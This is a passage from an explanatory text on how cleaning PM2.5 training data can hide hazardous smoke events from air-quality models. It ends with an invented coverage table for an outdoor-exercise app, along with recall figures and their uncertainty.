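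Suppose a station's PM2.5 readings average 14 with a standard deviation of 25, and a developer deletes every reading more than three standard deviations above the average. This removes everything above 89 (14 + 3 × 25), including every hazardous reading, so the model never trains on the worst air. If the developer cleans the test data the same way, testing won't reveal the problem. Such deletions are hard to document afterwards because a finished dataset rarely shows what someone removed.

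The California benchmark handled high readings well. It kept values up to 1,249, changed only negative readings (to zero), and did not fill gaps with estimates. But it dropped 484 of the 1,375 sequences because they were shorter than 72 hours. Those sequences may include both brief fires and severe ones in which the monitor lost power. The paper doesn't compare the smoke in the dropped sequences with the smoke in the rest.

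The power-cut study's choice of dates could have had a similar effect. Essus and colleagues included only dates with unusual outages in at least 40 counties, which favored widespread events. A tornado that cut power to nearly everyone in 20 counties would have been left out unless at least 20 other counties had unusual outages the same day.

Training data can also understate pollution even when nobody has deleted anything. Foehn learned from estimates that combine satellite data, weather and station measurements. At Indian stations, these estimates were 5.9 micrograms too low on average, and Foehn's forecasts were 10.9 too low. A model can therefore amplify an error in its training data.

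A safer filter flags a suspicious reading and keeps it until someone compares it with nearby stations, satellite images or reports of a fire. Developers can then count how many readings each cleaning rule would remove at each severity level. If a rule removes 0.1% of all readings but 60% of those above 225.5, it is probably deleting readings from real disasters.

### A coverage table for an outdoor-activity app

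A coverage table puts the counts and the test results side by side. The table below is an invented example for an app that recommends when to exercise outdoors. The developers count each episode of smoke once, however many fires and stations it involved, and hold out about a fifth of the episodes for testing. An episode counts as flagged if the app issued a warning before PM2.5 passed 35.5.

| Condition | Episodes in training | Episodes withheld | Flagged in time | What the app does |
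|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of 35.5 to 125.5 | 160 | 40 | 36 | Recommends an hour |
| Peak of 125.5 to 225.5 | 32 | 8 | 6 | Recommends an hour, but puts the latest reading and official advice first |
| Peak of 225.5 to 600 | 8 | 2 | 1 | Recommends no hour and shows the official warning |
| Peak above 600 | 0 | 0 | Untested | Recommends no hour and shows the official warning |
| Nearest monitor offline during smoke | 4 | 1 | 0 | Says that it has no current reading and shows the official advice |

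The last row overlaps with the others, since a monitor can fail in smoke of any severity. The app flagged 43 of the 50 withheld episodes in the first four rows, a recall of 86%. Most of those episodes were mild, which makes the figure less reassuring.

The small numbers also make the recall in the severe rows very uncertain. For 36 out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 97%. For 6 out of 8, it runs from about 35% to 97%, and for 1 out of 2, from about 1% to 99%. The developers know almost nothing about how well the app performs in hazardous smoke, so it gives no hourly recommendation there.

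The height of a peak is unknown in advance, so the app should follow the most cautious row indicated by the latest reading, any forecast or any official alert. If the reading is 90 but officials have warned of hazardous smoke by the afternoon, the third row applies.

The table also helps the developers decide which data to collect next. Eight more episodes above 225.5, perhaps from Oregon or British Columbia, would double the number in the training data, while another 40 mild ones would change very little.
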